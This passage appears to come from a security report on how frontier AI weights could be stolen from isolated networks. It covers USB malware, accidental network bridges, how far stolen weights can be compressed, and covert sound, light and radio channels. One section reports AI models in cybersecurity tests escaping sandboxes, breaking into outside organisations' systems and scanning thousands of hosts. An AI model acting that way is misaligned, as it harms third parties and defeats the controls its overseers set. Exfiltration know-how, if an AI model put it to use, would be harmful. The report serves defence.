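The most recent detailed case is Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The attack starts with a shortcut file that opens an article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict while installing malware in the background. The malware includes a complete copy of the Ruby programming language, renamed to look like a USB utility.

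Two components then work on USB drives. One hides the user's files and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that opening one on another computer infects that computer. The other creates a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin and uses it to carry commands in and files out. It collects the files the operators ask for, a full listing of the computer's files, and details of its hardware and network. The campaign also installs a program that can record keystrokes, sound and video.

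The component that infects drives ignores any with less than 2 GB free, whereas Stuxnet needed only 5 MB. The 2 GB minimum is weak evidence of how much the attackers meant to steal, because they need space for the Ruby software they bring in. Park analyses the tools and does not identify an isolated network that they entered. Ruby Jumper therefore shows that a state-backed group still thought the method worth building tools for, but not that it worked.

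Other groups kept using removable drives in 2025. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes SnakeDisk, a USB worm that runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand. In November, Help Net Security's *Russia-linked hackers intensify attacks as global APT activity shifts* reported that groups aligned with China still spread malware on removable media. Both reports suggest that staff in government offices still plug in USB sticks, but neither is evidence of theft from an isolated network.

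### No haul the size of a model

These tools mostly looked for small files. According to ESET's *Sednit espionage group attacking air gapped networks* (2014), USBStealer searched for files where the encryption program PGP stores its keys, other files ending in ".key", and files with names on a short list. It gathered them in one folder on the isolated computer and moved them out when a marked stick came back. A key file is a few kilobytes. The malware USBferry, which the security company Trend Micro traced to the group Tropic Trooper, was used to steal documents about defence, the ocean and ships.

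Trend Micro's *USB Thief Malware Targets Air-gapped Systems* describes USB Thief as "capable of stealing huge volumes of data". This is a claim about what the malware could do, and no measured amount supports it.

No malware is publicly known to have carried a file of hundreds of gigabytes or more out of an isolated network. This is weak evidence that such a theft is difficult, because spies who want keys and documents don't need to move terabytes, so the record contains few attempts, if any, at the kind of theft that an AI developer has to fear. The effort that ProjectSauron's designers made to keep their traffic small is better evidence that size is an obstacle.

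### Who gets caught

Security companies mostly learn about new malware from their own products, which report suspicious files from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no such reports, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. This explains the gaps in the cases above. Researchers often recover the part of the operation that ran on a connected computer and have to infer the rest, including the step that matters most for weight theft, moving data from the isolated machine onto the drive.

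Leaked CIA documents give a rough check on how many cases researchers miss. Three of ESET's 17 frameworks (Brutal Kangaroo, Emotional Simian and EZCheese) are known only from Vault 7, a collection of the agency's hacking documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The documents describe them as in operation between 2013 and 2016, yet ESET found no samples in the wild. So researchers had detected none of the three frameworks that became known by other means. Three is a tiny sample, and the CIA may have used these tools rarely, but it would be surprising if the other 14 were most of what existed. That fits what RAND's interviewees said about state attacks.

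The known victims also differ from an AI data centre. Most were embassies, government offices and military bodies, where people work on Windows PCs and carry documents on USB sticks. There are exceptions, though. Kaspersky found malware built for the isolated networks of industrial organisations in Eastern Europe, with separate modules for cataloguing removable drives, taking screenshots and infecting newly connected drives. AI training clusters mostly run Linux, and nobody needs to plug a personal USB stick into their servers, which removes the most common way in. This offers little protection against a state, however. Attackers targeted Windows because their victims used it, and Stuxnet's developers learned to program Siemens controllers when they needed to. The staff terminals inside an AI developer's boundary might well run Windows anyway.

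A bigger limitation is that the record includes only successes. Nobody publishes a list of isolated networks that attackers tried and failed to enter, so a count of 17 frameworks in 15 years does not show how often attacks on a well-run air gap succeed.

Trend Micro's account of Tropic Trooper comes closest to showing what strict controls achieve. The group knew that military sites might demand biometric checks, or test USB drives on a quarantined machine before letting them near the isolated network. It therefore looked for related organisations with weaker security, and Trend Micro watched it move from a military hospital to the military's isolated network. The controls seem to have made a direct attack unattractive. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the hospital could be a contractor, an equipment supplier or a small office at the far end of an encrypted link.

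### ESET's countermeasures

In its press release on the study, ESET (2021) recommends starting with the computers that have internet access. Staff should open email only in an isolated environment, because email is a common way to infect the machine that later infects the USB drives. For the air-gapped systems, ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports, or at least keeping them only on machines that need them. It also advises sites to clean every drive before it is plugged in, stop Windows from running programs from removable drives, and check the isolated systems regularly for malware. SecurityWeek's summary adds keeping isolated machines up to date, which takes some effort because every update has to be carried in by hand.

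ESET advises blocking what attackers are known to do before worrying about techniques seen only in laboratories, and admits that this advice is not revolutionary. It is sensible for an office network. An AI developer has to take the possibility of undiscovered methods more seriously, since it expects to face the groups that are best at staying undiscovered.

The cases also show where the advice should be stricter. Scanning the files on a drive would miss ProjectSauron's hidden partition, because an ordinary scanner reads only the partition that Windows recognizes. It is safer to copy the approved files onto a new drive that belongs to the isolated site and keep the original drive outside. Copying approved files to a new drive on the way out would also leave behind the hidden partition and anything GoldenDealer had stored in a hidden folder. It would still let out a stolen document appended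 to an approved Word file, although half a terabyte of weights would hardly fit in one.

Apart from removing USB ports, ESET's measures mainly keep malware out or help to find it afterwards. ESET was writing for organisations whose secrets fit in a few megabytes, so limiting the volume of outgoing data would do little for them.

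## Are networks that are called isolated really isolated?

Most of the malware described so far relied on somebody carrying a USB stick, because the networks it attacked had no other way out. Some networks that count as isolated do have another way out, unknown to the people who run them. A technician forgets to unplug a cable, a laptop is connected to two networks at once, or an administrator changes a firewall rule for an afternoon and never changes it back. The attacker doesn't have to create the opening if malware already inside keeps checking for one. GoldenJackal's program, which repeatedly tested for an internet connection, would have detected one quickly.

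### Accidental connections on classified networks

Operators of many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for contact with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks.

This is one person's estimate, and RAND cites no second source for it. It is unclear whether the 300 events happened on one network or across all the tested networks. That would be almost one a day on a single network, or about three a year on each of a hundred networks. RAND does not say how long the openings lasted or how much data could have passed through them. Even on the most cautious reading, the estimate implies that networks run by vetted staff under strict rules still come into contact with the internet by accident.

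The tests resemble a plumber's use of dye to find a leak, and RAND notes that some people call them "blue-dye testing". Staff install a program inside the isolated network that copies itself from machine to machine, as a worm would, and tries to contact a particular address on the internet. If a message arrives there, the network has a path to the internet, and staff can look for it using the machine's name and the time if the message includes them. Because the program copies itself, it can reach forgotten machines, which are unlikely to be on the administrators' list of machines to test.

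This kind of test can miss an opening that lasts a few minutes between two attempts, and it finds only the kinds of connection that its authors thought to try. It would not detect someone carrying data on a USB stick. If no alarm goes off, the test program may also have stopped working, so staff need to open a path on purpose now and then to check the alarm. RAND asks for automated testing from SL4 upwards and adds a manual version, in which a team starts at the server that holds the weights, searches for creative ways out and closes the ones it finds.

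### What assessors found at industrial plants

Industrial companies usually run two networks. The control network operates the machinery, and the business network carries email, orders and accounts. Companies tend to describe the control network as isolated.

Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in May 2011 that, in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found the control network separated from the business network. It found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

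The assessments were voluntary, and some companies had asked for the department's help because of an intrusion, so the sample was not random. McGurk did not say how many companies had claimed to have an air gap. A connection to the business network does not always mean a connection to the internet, although most business networks have one. The testimony is also 15 years old. Still, if a fair share of plants had been properly separated, the department should have found at least one in hundreds of visits.

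Although the programming PCs that Symantec described were offline, the controllers themselves may have other links to the rest of the company.

An AI developer has an advantage over these plants because it can plan a new data centre's network boundary from the start. McGurk said that many of the plants' systems were 10, 20 or 30 years old and could not take new security software. But a plant with 250 connections probably acquired them gradually, and a new data centre could do the same.

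### Where the connections come from

Most links between a supposedly isolated network and another network begin as a solution to a practical problem. Suppose a manager wants production figures on an office computer. A quick solution is a computer with two network cards, one connected to the production network and one to the office network, which collects the figures from the first and makes them available on the second. Its settings determine whether it also passes other traffic between the networks, and anyone who takes control of it can reach both. A network diagram that shows computers but not their network cards won't reveal the link.

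Most data-centre servers contain a small separate computer, called a management controller, that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. This controller often has its own network port. If someone plugs that port into the office network, the server is on two networks, even though its main network card is connected to the isolated one.

Maintenance brings in equipment that the site does not control. A technician may plug a laptop into an isolated machine after using it on the internet. If its mobile connection is still on, the laptop joins the two networks until the job is done. Suppliers of cooling, power or storage equipment may also fit modems so that their engineers can diagnose faults remotely, and the customer's security team may never be told. RAND lists the case of the US retailer Target, where attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used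 its access to enter Target's network. Target's network was never isolated, but a data centre depends on its cooling contractors at least as much as a shop does.

Software that expects to fetch updates or check its licence online may stop working behind an air gap. The proper remedy is to bring the update in through the approved transfer point, which might take days. Opening the firewall to the supplier's address takes a minute, so staff may do that instead, and the opening remains until someone remembers to close it.

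In other cases, only a setting separated systems from the internet. RAND cites figures showing that more than 11 per cent of over 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved an organisation disclosing information by mistake. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the control panels of Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of servers, open to the internet without a password. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data because an access token, a kind of digital key, covered more files than intended. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB, so the exposed data was as large as 19 such models.

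None of these systems had an air gap, so they are weak evidence about networks with no cable leading out. They are good evidence about logical gaps, which consist of the same kind of settings. Users quickly report a missing connection, but nobody complains about a setting that wrongly allows one, because it inconveniences no one.

### Outages that lead staff to bridge the gap

An attacker can exploit this impatience. RAND describes an operation that disrupts an important service in the expectation that staff, hurrying to restore it, will bypass their own defences, for example by connecting a debugging device to a system meant to stay isolated. The attacker does not need access to the weights to do this, and may only need to break something less well protected that the isolated system depends on, such as the power supply, the cooling or a batch of replacement parts.

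The method exploits people's incentives. A large, idle training cluster loses a great deal of money every hour, and managers will judge the engineer on call by how soon it runs again. The engineer can see the cost of the outage but not the risk of plugging in a laptop. Staff are also easier to trick during an emergency, because they expect strangers to call and offer help.

RAND gives no example of a provoked outage alongside this warning, so the method remains plausible but has no public case to support it. RAND's interviewees described a related weakness. In some systems with several layers of access control, a few people in operations or legal departments hold "break glass" access, which overrides the other controls in an emergency. Some of these people have little technical knowledge, which makes them easier to attack.

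RAND's ban on outside devices at SL5 is meant for situations like an outage in the middle of a training run. The rule is only realistic if the site already has diagnostic tools, spare parts and qualified staff inside the boundary. Otherwise, the company has to choose between following the rule and continuing the run. RAND wants the security team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, and such an outage would show whether it does.

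### The AI test environments of 2026

In 2026 AI companies found the same fault in their own testing. To measure how well a model can hack, testers place it in a closed environment, or sandbox, with simulated computers to attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such a sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and had reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

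Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described a simpler failure. In tests set up with Irregular, an Israeli security company, the machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

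Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This was false, and nobody had checked it. Anthropic later wrote that it would have found the problem sooner if it had carefully validated every internet path before the tests and monitored the logs live.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular had overseen. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's position that all four companies' cases were one issue, which it had told them about in late July. The companies disclosed separately, with Google last, so the four disclosures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes these misconfigured environments from OpenAI's Hugging Face case, where the isolation existed and the models broke it. Continuous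 testing would probably have caught the misconfigurations, but it offers less protection against an unknown flaw, because the route out may stay closed until someone exploits it.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that the repair was simple and took less than a day. Lahav also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, so ignorance of the subject was evidently not the cause.

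Most of this account comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also says that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so no weights were at risk. A sandbox that staff set up for a test is much less secure than a sealed building, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for air-gapped data centres.

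An accidental opening in an isolated network used to be dangerous mainly if an attacker's program happened to be waiting for it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others. If AI systems do much of the research inside an isolated network, as the SL5 standard expects, many programs inside will try one route after another when a task is blocked, and they may find a forgotten connection before the security team does.

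### Testing isolation all the time

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, concluded that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When Anthropic searched its internal evaluations, it found further sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

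Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants a monitor to watch each run and end it if the model exceeds its scope. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access rather than say there is none, so that the instruction still holds if the configuration is wrong.

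Anthropic had already begun a wider effort in April to harden its systems, which included setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This default makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain when an administrator forgets to allow a connection they need, but nobody complains when an administrator forgets to block one.

RAND's SL3 and SL4 measures for protecting weights add other checks. Staff keep a protected reference copy of all security-relevant software and frequently compare the running systems with it. They have to correct any mismatch, whether it came from an intruder or a colleague's mistake. They also sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, which would catch a supplier's modem that software checks cannot detect. Any communication across the boundary that does not match one of a small set of known patterns raises an alert.

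SC Media's commentary argues that a testing company should be able to establish, months later, which configuration each run used. The operator of a weights network needs similar records. If it discovers an open path, it cannot tell whether a model was stolen unless it can find out when the path opened and which machines could have used it.

Some in the security industry now treat isolation less as a property of the wiring than as a goal that operators have to keep meeting. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the training organisation SANS, says modern systems redefine isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". This view is right that isolation needs checking, but it could also become an excuse to call a connected system isolated because somebody monitors it. Monitoring finds an opening only after it exists. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit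 per second, 500 GB of weights would take a little over an hour to leave, so a whole model could be copied out between two weekly tests that both find nothing wrong.

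## How many bytes would a thief have to move?

The figure of 500 GB rests on two assumptions: the model has a trillion weights, and each takes up 4 bits of storage. Changing either one changes the payload, which is the number of bytes a thief must move to obtain a usable copy. The formula is short:

payload in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters, or weights, times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, so a reference model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. Engineers often shrink a model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a short list of values. With 4 bits per weight, the list has 16 values and the reference model takes up 500 GB. The average can also be close to or below one bit, because a single code can represent a group of weights.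 The reference model would take up 144 GB at 1.15 bits per weight and 12.5 GB at 0.1 bits.

The largest of these four sizes is 160 times the smallest. The number of bytes a thief would have to move depends on how much rounding can degrade the model before it is no longer worth stealing.

### How large real models are

The reference model is about the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) lists Kimi K2 at 1,026 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder at 480 billion. DeepSeek-V3, which *Collaborative Compression for Large-Scale MoE Deployment on Edge* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies, has 671 billion. Open models can also be far smaller. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) uses two models from 2026 that fit on a desktop machine.

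Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish parameter counts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (2026) | 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | 36 billion | 72 GB | 18 GB |
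| Qwen3-Coder (2025) | 480 billion | 960 GB | 240 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,026 billion | 2.1 TB | 513 GB |
| GPT-4 (assumed) | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 TB | 900 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the 4-bit column. The "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6 that Jha used is 22.3 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter, because such formats store some parts of a model more precisely than others. At that rate the reference model would be 620 GB.

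### Compressing first and repairing later

Most people who compress a model want to use it straight away, so they stop before its quality drops much. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can repair a badly damaged copy with further training, at a small fraction of the original training cost. The thief can therefore discard far more of the model before the transfer than an ordinary user would.

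The tests used two small Alibaba models, scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after repair | Same rate applied to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | uncompressed | 56.5 | 2 TB |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 254 GB |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 144 GB |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 73 GB |
| Qwen2-7B | uncompressed | 70.5 | 2 TB |
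| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 376 GB |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 283 GB |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 188 GB |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run immediately, scored 23.5 at the same size, which is no better than guessing. The repair took a billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the original model. Brown and colleagues also gave the same training to a network with random weights, and it scored only 25.6. Since the repair training could not teach the answers from scratch, the compressed weights must have kept most of what the model knew.

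However, MMLU probably makes the compressed copy look better than it is. On ordinary web text, the copy's average prediction error (the "log loss") was 3.69, compared with 3.28 for the original, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability.

The larger model did much worse. Brown and colleagues point out that at 1.5 bits it scored 14.5 points higher with their method than with AQLM. A thief would care more about the drop from the uncompressed score, which was 22 points, nearly half of the model's original margin over guessing. At 3 bits, their method had no advantage over AQLM.

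This does not prove that larger models are harder to compress, because Qwen2-7B received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as Qwen2-1.5B, despite having more than four times as many parameters. A state that stole a frontier model would probably do more repair training than that.

### The 0.1-bit figure

An earlier abstract by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs. The 2026 paper claimed 16 to 100 times. The 1.15-bit result is a compression of about 14 times, and much higher figures rest on a different kind of evidence.

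The evidence on compression comes mainly from Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues compressed its weights to various sizes and measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals. The average error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, and they suggest that the whole model might compress that far. They lacked the resources for a full evaluation, so they have not shown that the model would still work after that much compression.

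A model may not work even if the average error in its weights is small. Even measures much closer to a model's behaviour can be misleading. When Jha deleted a random half of one model's components, the remainder predicted unseen code better than the intact model by the usual measure, but it solved 31 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 89 per cent for the intact model. In Brown and colleagues' own tests on Pythia-70m, a tiny research model, performance after repair fell more steeply below about 0.5 or 0.6 bits.

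The best argument for taking 0.1 bits seriously is that larger models had smaller errors at the same number of bits, both in the Pythia family and between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. If that trend continued, a model with a trillion parameters might compress further than any model in the experiments. The trend may be partly an artefact, though, because the error measure depends on the magnitude of the individual weights. Larger models tend to have smaller weights, so their errors would look smaller even if the compression were no better.

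### Evidence from larger models

Chen and colleagues shrank DeepSeek-V3, a model much closer to frontier size, from 1.3 TB to 103 GB without any repair training. At that size, it can run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory at a little over five tokens per second. This is about 1.2 bits per original parameter. At the same rate, the reference model would take up 154 GB, close to the 144 GB suggested by the experiment on Qwen2-1.5B.

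Chen and colleagues' comparison did not include the uncompressed model, so the loss of ability relative to the original is unknown. They gave detailed scores for a slightly larger version of 130 GB, which scored 84.6 on MMLU, compared with 85.6 for a 230 GB version. Both scored about 93.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The compression method made a large difference. A cruder compression to 140 GB scored only 75.5 on MMLU, and an even smaller version made with the same standard software produced garbled text. A state's engineers would presumably use the better method.

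Chen and colleagues also compressed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, to 210 GB and compared it with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that took up 233 GB at 8 bits. The compressed R1 scored 74 to Qwen3's 68 on graduate-level science questions, and the two tied on a mathematics competition. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies, but it suggests that a thief who can move only a fixed number of bytes should take the largest model and compress it to fit.

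Jha found similar results with Qwen3.6. Compressing the whole model down to a nominal 3 bits caused essentially no loss in programming ability. Compressing it further reduced that ability, but much of the loss disappeared when each version had one chance to correct its failed programs using feedback from the tests. With that chance, a 13 GB copy solved 86.0 per cent of the problems and a 38 GB copy solved 85.8 per cent. Single-attempt scores may therefore understate how useful a heavily compressed copy would be to someone who can let it retry.

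### Would part of a model be enough?

Every open model in the table of sizes is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its main layers contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so only 32 billion of its 1,026 billion parameters are used for any one token. A thief might be able to copy only some of the experts.

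Lasby and colleagues took a 4-bit copy of Kimi K2 and removed the half of its experts that contributed least on sample tasks, without retraining the model. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the reduced model scored 57.6 per cent against 55.4 for the full one, a difference too small to be meaningful. On multiple-choice questions the score fell from 78.0 to 64.3, and on tool use from 66.6 to 56.4. The sharpest drop was on tool use over several turns, from 35.5 to 16.4. So half of Kimi K2 would still be good at programming but poor at work that takes many steps with outside tools.

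A state that wanted a model for writing attack software might accept that trade-off. Doing so would cut the payload for the reference model at 4 bits to a little over 250 GB, because almost all of the parameters are in the experts.

But the thief has to pick the right half. In Jha's experiments, a well-chosen half of Qwen3.6 kept the full model's score on one set of programming problems and lost about four points on another, but became much worse at predicting general text. A random half solved 31 per cent of the first set. No single selection rule worked for every model. The rule that did best on Qwen3.6 lowered Gemma's score by 16.5 points, and the rule that suited Gemma ruined Qwen3.6 when Jha kept only a quarter of the experts. Lasby and colleagues found that keeping the experts Kimi K2 used most often reduced its score on the software bugs to zero.

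To choose well which experts to remove, a thief therefore has to run the model on a lot of sample text and then test the result. A thief who can copy files but cannot run the model would be guessing, and one who can run it has to do extra work inside the victim's network, which gives the defender another chance to notice. Copying the whole model at fewer bits per parameter avoids this problem. Jha found that this was also the better way to save space, except at budgets below about 3 bits per parameter, where removing experts was better.

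A few experts matter far more than their size suggests. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from Qwen3-30B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing three others changed nothing. DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself and could no longer reason after losing its own "super experts". *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that removing two of the 1,664 experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered accuracy more than carefully removing half of them.

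Guarding a handful of experts especially closely and worrying less about the rest would be a weak defence. *What We Keep of What We Forget* found no super experts in two other models, and both works measured the damage immediately after removal. Brown and colleagues' argument about repair suggests that a thief could try to train replacements for the missing experts, which would be a tiny part of the model.

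RAND warned in 2024 that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities, and considered the value of one per cent unclear. Jha's tests come closest to checking the first point. Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts still solved 79 per cent of the programming problems, and 84 per cent after a light retraining that took under three hours on a single desktop device. Gemma, cut by the same rule, solved none. So RAND's worry is justified for some models and some skills. One per cent of the reference model would be about 20 GB at 16 bits. Its value is still unsettled, but a random one per cent of the experts would almost certainly be useless alone.

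The savings from dropping experts and from using fewer bits do not simply multiply. Keeping half the experts at 1.15 bits would shrink the reference model to about 72 GB, but none of these experiments went that far. Chen and colleagues reached 103 GB by removing only a quarter of the experts and storing the rest at about 1.6 bits.

### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tried three ways in which a developer could alter the weights themselves to frustrate a thief.

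One defence was to train a small model slightly further so that its weights became harder to compress. At the same quality, the compressed copy grew by 3 to 10 per cent. On a 144 GB payload, this adds 4 to 14 GB, which would hardly matter to a thief.

Brown and colleagues also examined a defence that Shlegeris proposed in 2023, in which the developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks do not fit together. They found that a thief can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form, which took little compute for a single layer. Recovering a whole model this way looked much harder, so the defence might still slow down a theft that takes months.

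The recommended defence is a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and it could be read without error after brief further training. A developer who found a stolen copy could trace it to a data centre and date, then look for the vulnerability the thief had used.

A watermark doesn't reduce the payload or prevent the theft, and reading it requires access to the stolen weights. A criminal who publishes the weights provides that access, but a state that runs them in a secret facility does not. Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could remove the watermark on purpose. Their durability test also used only 1.2 million tokens of training, compared with a billion in their repair experiment, so it is unclear whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft they describe.

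### A range for the payload

In 2024, RAND advised developers to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits per weight, even if the developer stores more. To allow for undiscovered ways of shrinking a model, it also recommended treating a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its actual size in memory, and preferably less. For the reference model, this means 200 GB or less at 16 bits, and 50 GB or less for a copy already running at 4 bits.

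Later work has used up much of that margin. Chen and colleagues' compression of DeepSeek-V3 needs no repair training and implies a size of 154 GB, already below 200 GB.

On present evidence, the payload for the reference model is between about 150 and 500 GB. A copy near 500 GB would work immediately and lose very little quality. The 150 GB figure comes from a single large model, and the loss of quality is unknown. There is little evidence for payloads below 150 GB. The only direct test of compression equivalent to about 70 GB used a very small model, which lost eight points on MMLU, and the 12.5 GB figure remains a conjecture.

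A developer setting a limit on outgoing data should still plan for about 50 GB, because a limit based on too large a payload could let a thief take the model, which is worse than the inconvenience of a limit that is tighter than necessary. All these figures are proportional to the number of parameters, which the developer knows and outsiders mostly have to guess.

The most useful experiment for narrowing the range would be to compress an open model of several hundred billion parameters to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 bits per parameter, give each copy as much repair training as a state could afford, and compare the copies with the uncompressed original. The comparison should include long programming tasks and tool use, because some of the damage to Qwen2-1.5B did not show up in multiple-choice scores, and tool use declined most when Kimi K2 lost half its experts. AI companies could run the same test privately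 on their own models, and would need to repeat it as compression methods improve.

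## Could the weights leave through sound, light or radio emissions?

A computer with no network cable still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and malware can vary these to send data, for example by making a status light blink. Security researchers call a path like this, which nobody built to carry data, a covert channel. To steal a trillion-parameter model, a thief would need a channel fast enough to move the 150 to 500 GB that a usable copy probably takes up.

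Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who has been finding new covert channels for more than a decade. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews channels that use sound, radio, electric current, magnetic fields, light, heat and vibration.

### How malware makes a computer transmit

A program already running on the isolated computer turns the secret into ones and zeros and varies a physical signal, such as sound, light or radio emissions, to match them. A nearby receiver measures the variation and turns it back into data.

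*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes a simple way to send data by sound. The computer's loudspeaker plays one tone for a zero and a slightly higher one for a one, both too high for most people to hear. In one test setting, each tone lasts a twentieth of a second, which gives 20 bits per second. Each message starts with a fixed pattern that marks its beginning and ends with an error check. An infected smartwatch, worn by someone working at the computer, picks up the message and passes it on by Wi-Fi or mobile network. A watch is a worse receiver than a phone, because the wrist moves, the body absorbs sound and the microphone is weaker.

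Malware can still send data out of a computer that has no loudspeaker. It can vary the speed of the cooling fans, make components in the power supply whine, or access memory in a pattern that emits radio waves.

Covert channels differ from side channels, in which a computer leaks information during its normal work and the attacker only has to listen. Spies have used side channels for decades. RAND mentions that the CIA put microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up a cipher machine's emissions.

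### Rates, distances and receivers

Researchers have built covert channels of every type in Guri's review. The table below gives one example for each of five types. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) used noise from the power supply, *RAMBO* (2024) used radio waves from the memory, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) used the hard-drive activity light. Two other experiments by Guri and colleagues varied the processor's workload, BitWhisper to change its heat and PowerHammer to change the current it drew.

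| Type | Experiment | Reported rate | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | *POWER-SUPPLaY* | Up to 40 bits per second; 5 at the longer range | 1 m; 6 m | Microphone |
| Radio | *RAMBO* | 1,000 bits per second; 100 at the longer range | 3 m; 7 m | Software-defined radio (a radio that a computer tunes and decodes) |
| Light | *LED-it-GO* | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | Fast light sensor |
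| Heat | BitWhisper | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Temperature sensors of a neighbouring computer |
| Power line | PowerHammer | 10 or 1,000 bits per second, depending on where the sensor is | On the electrical wiring | Current sensor |

These rates fall quickly with distance. In *RAMBO*, the signal was about 6,000 times as strong as the background noise at half a metre but only about six times as strong at seven metres, so each bit had to last ten times as long there as at three metres. Even at three metres, 2 to 4 per cent of the bits arrived wrong. Correcting errors requires extra data, so if 3 per cent of bits are wrong at random, useful data can in theory arrive at no more than about 80 per cent of the raw rate.

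Published rates also need some caution, because they can differ for the same channel. *LED-it-GO* lists USBee, which makes a USB connection emit radio waves, at 4,800 bits per second, while *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) gives 160 to 640.

In 2020, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos reported a much higher rate with BitJabber, a channel that also makes a computer's memory emit radio waves. They put its speed at up to 300,000 bits per second over a few metres. Their paper's title calls it "The world's fastest electromagnetic covert channel", and it is probably the fastest of any type so far.

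The newest results are slower. SmartAttack introduced a new receiver. SPECTER, from October 2026, switches USB devices on and off in software. The charging status of a plugged-in phone then switches on and off, and an app on the phone reads the message from these changes at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. Choi and colleagues reached 1 bit per second on Windows with a USB mouse, whose light goes out when the computer disables it. On a Linux computer the phones worked, but none of the five accessories the team tried gave a usable signal. The team recommends the method only for short secrets.

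### Transfer times

Transfer time is the number of bits divided by the rate. At 1,000 bits per second, 500 GB (4 trillion bits) takes 4 billion seconds, or about 127 years. The times in the table are for a channel that runs day and night without errors.

| What the thief sends | 1 bit per second | 1,000 bits per second | 4,000 bits per second | 300,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
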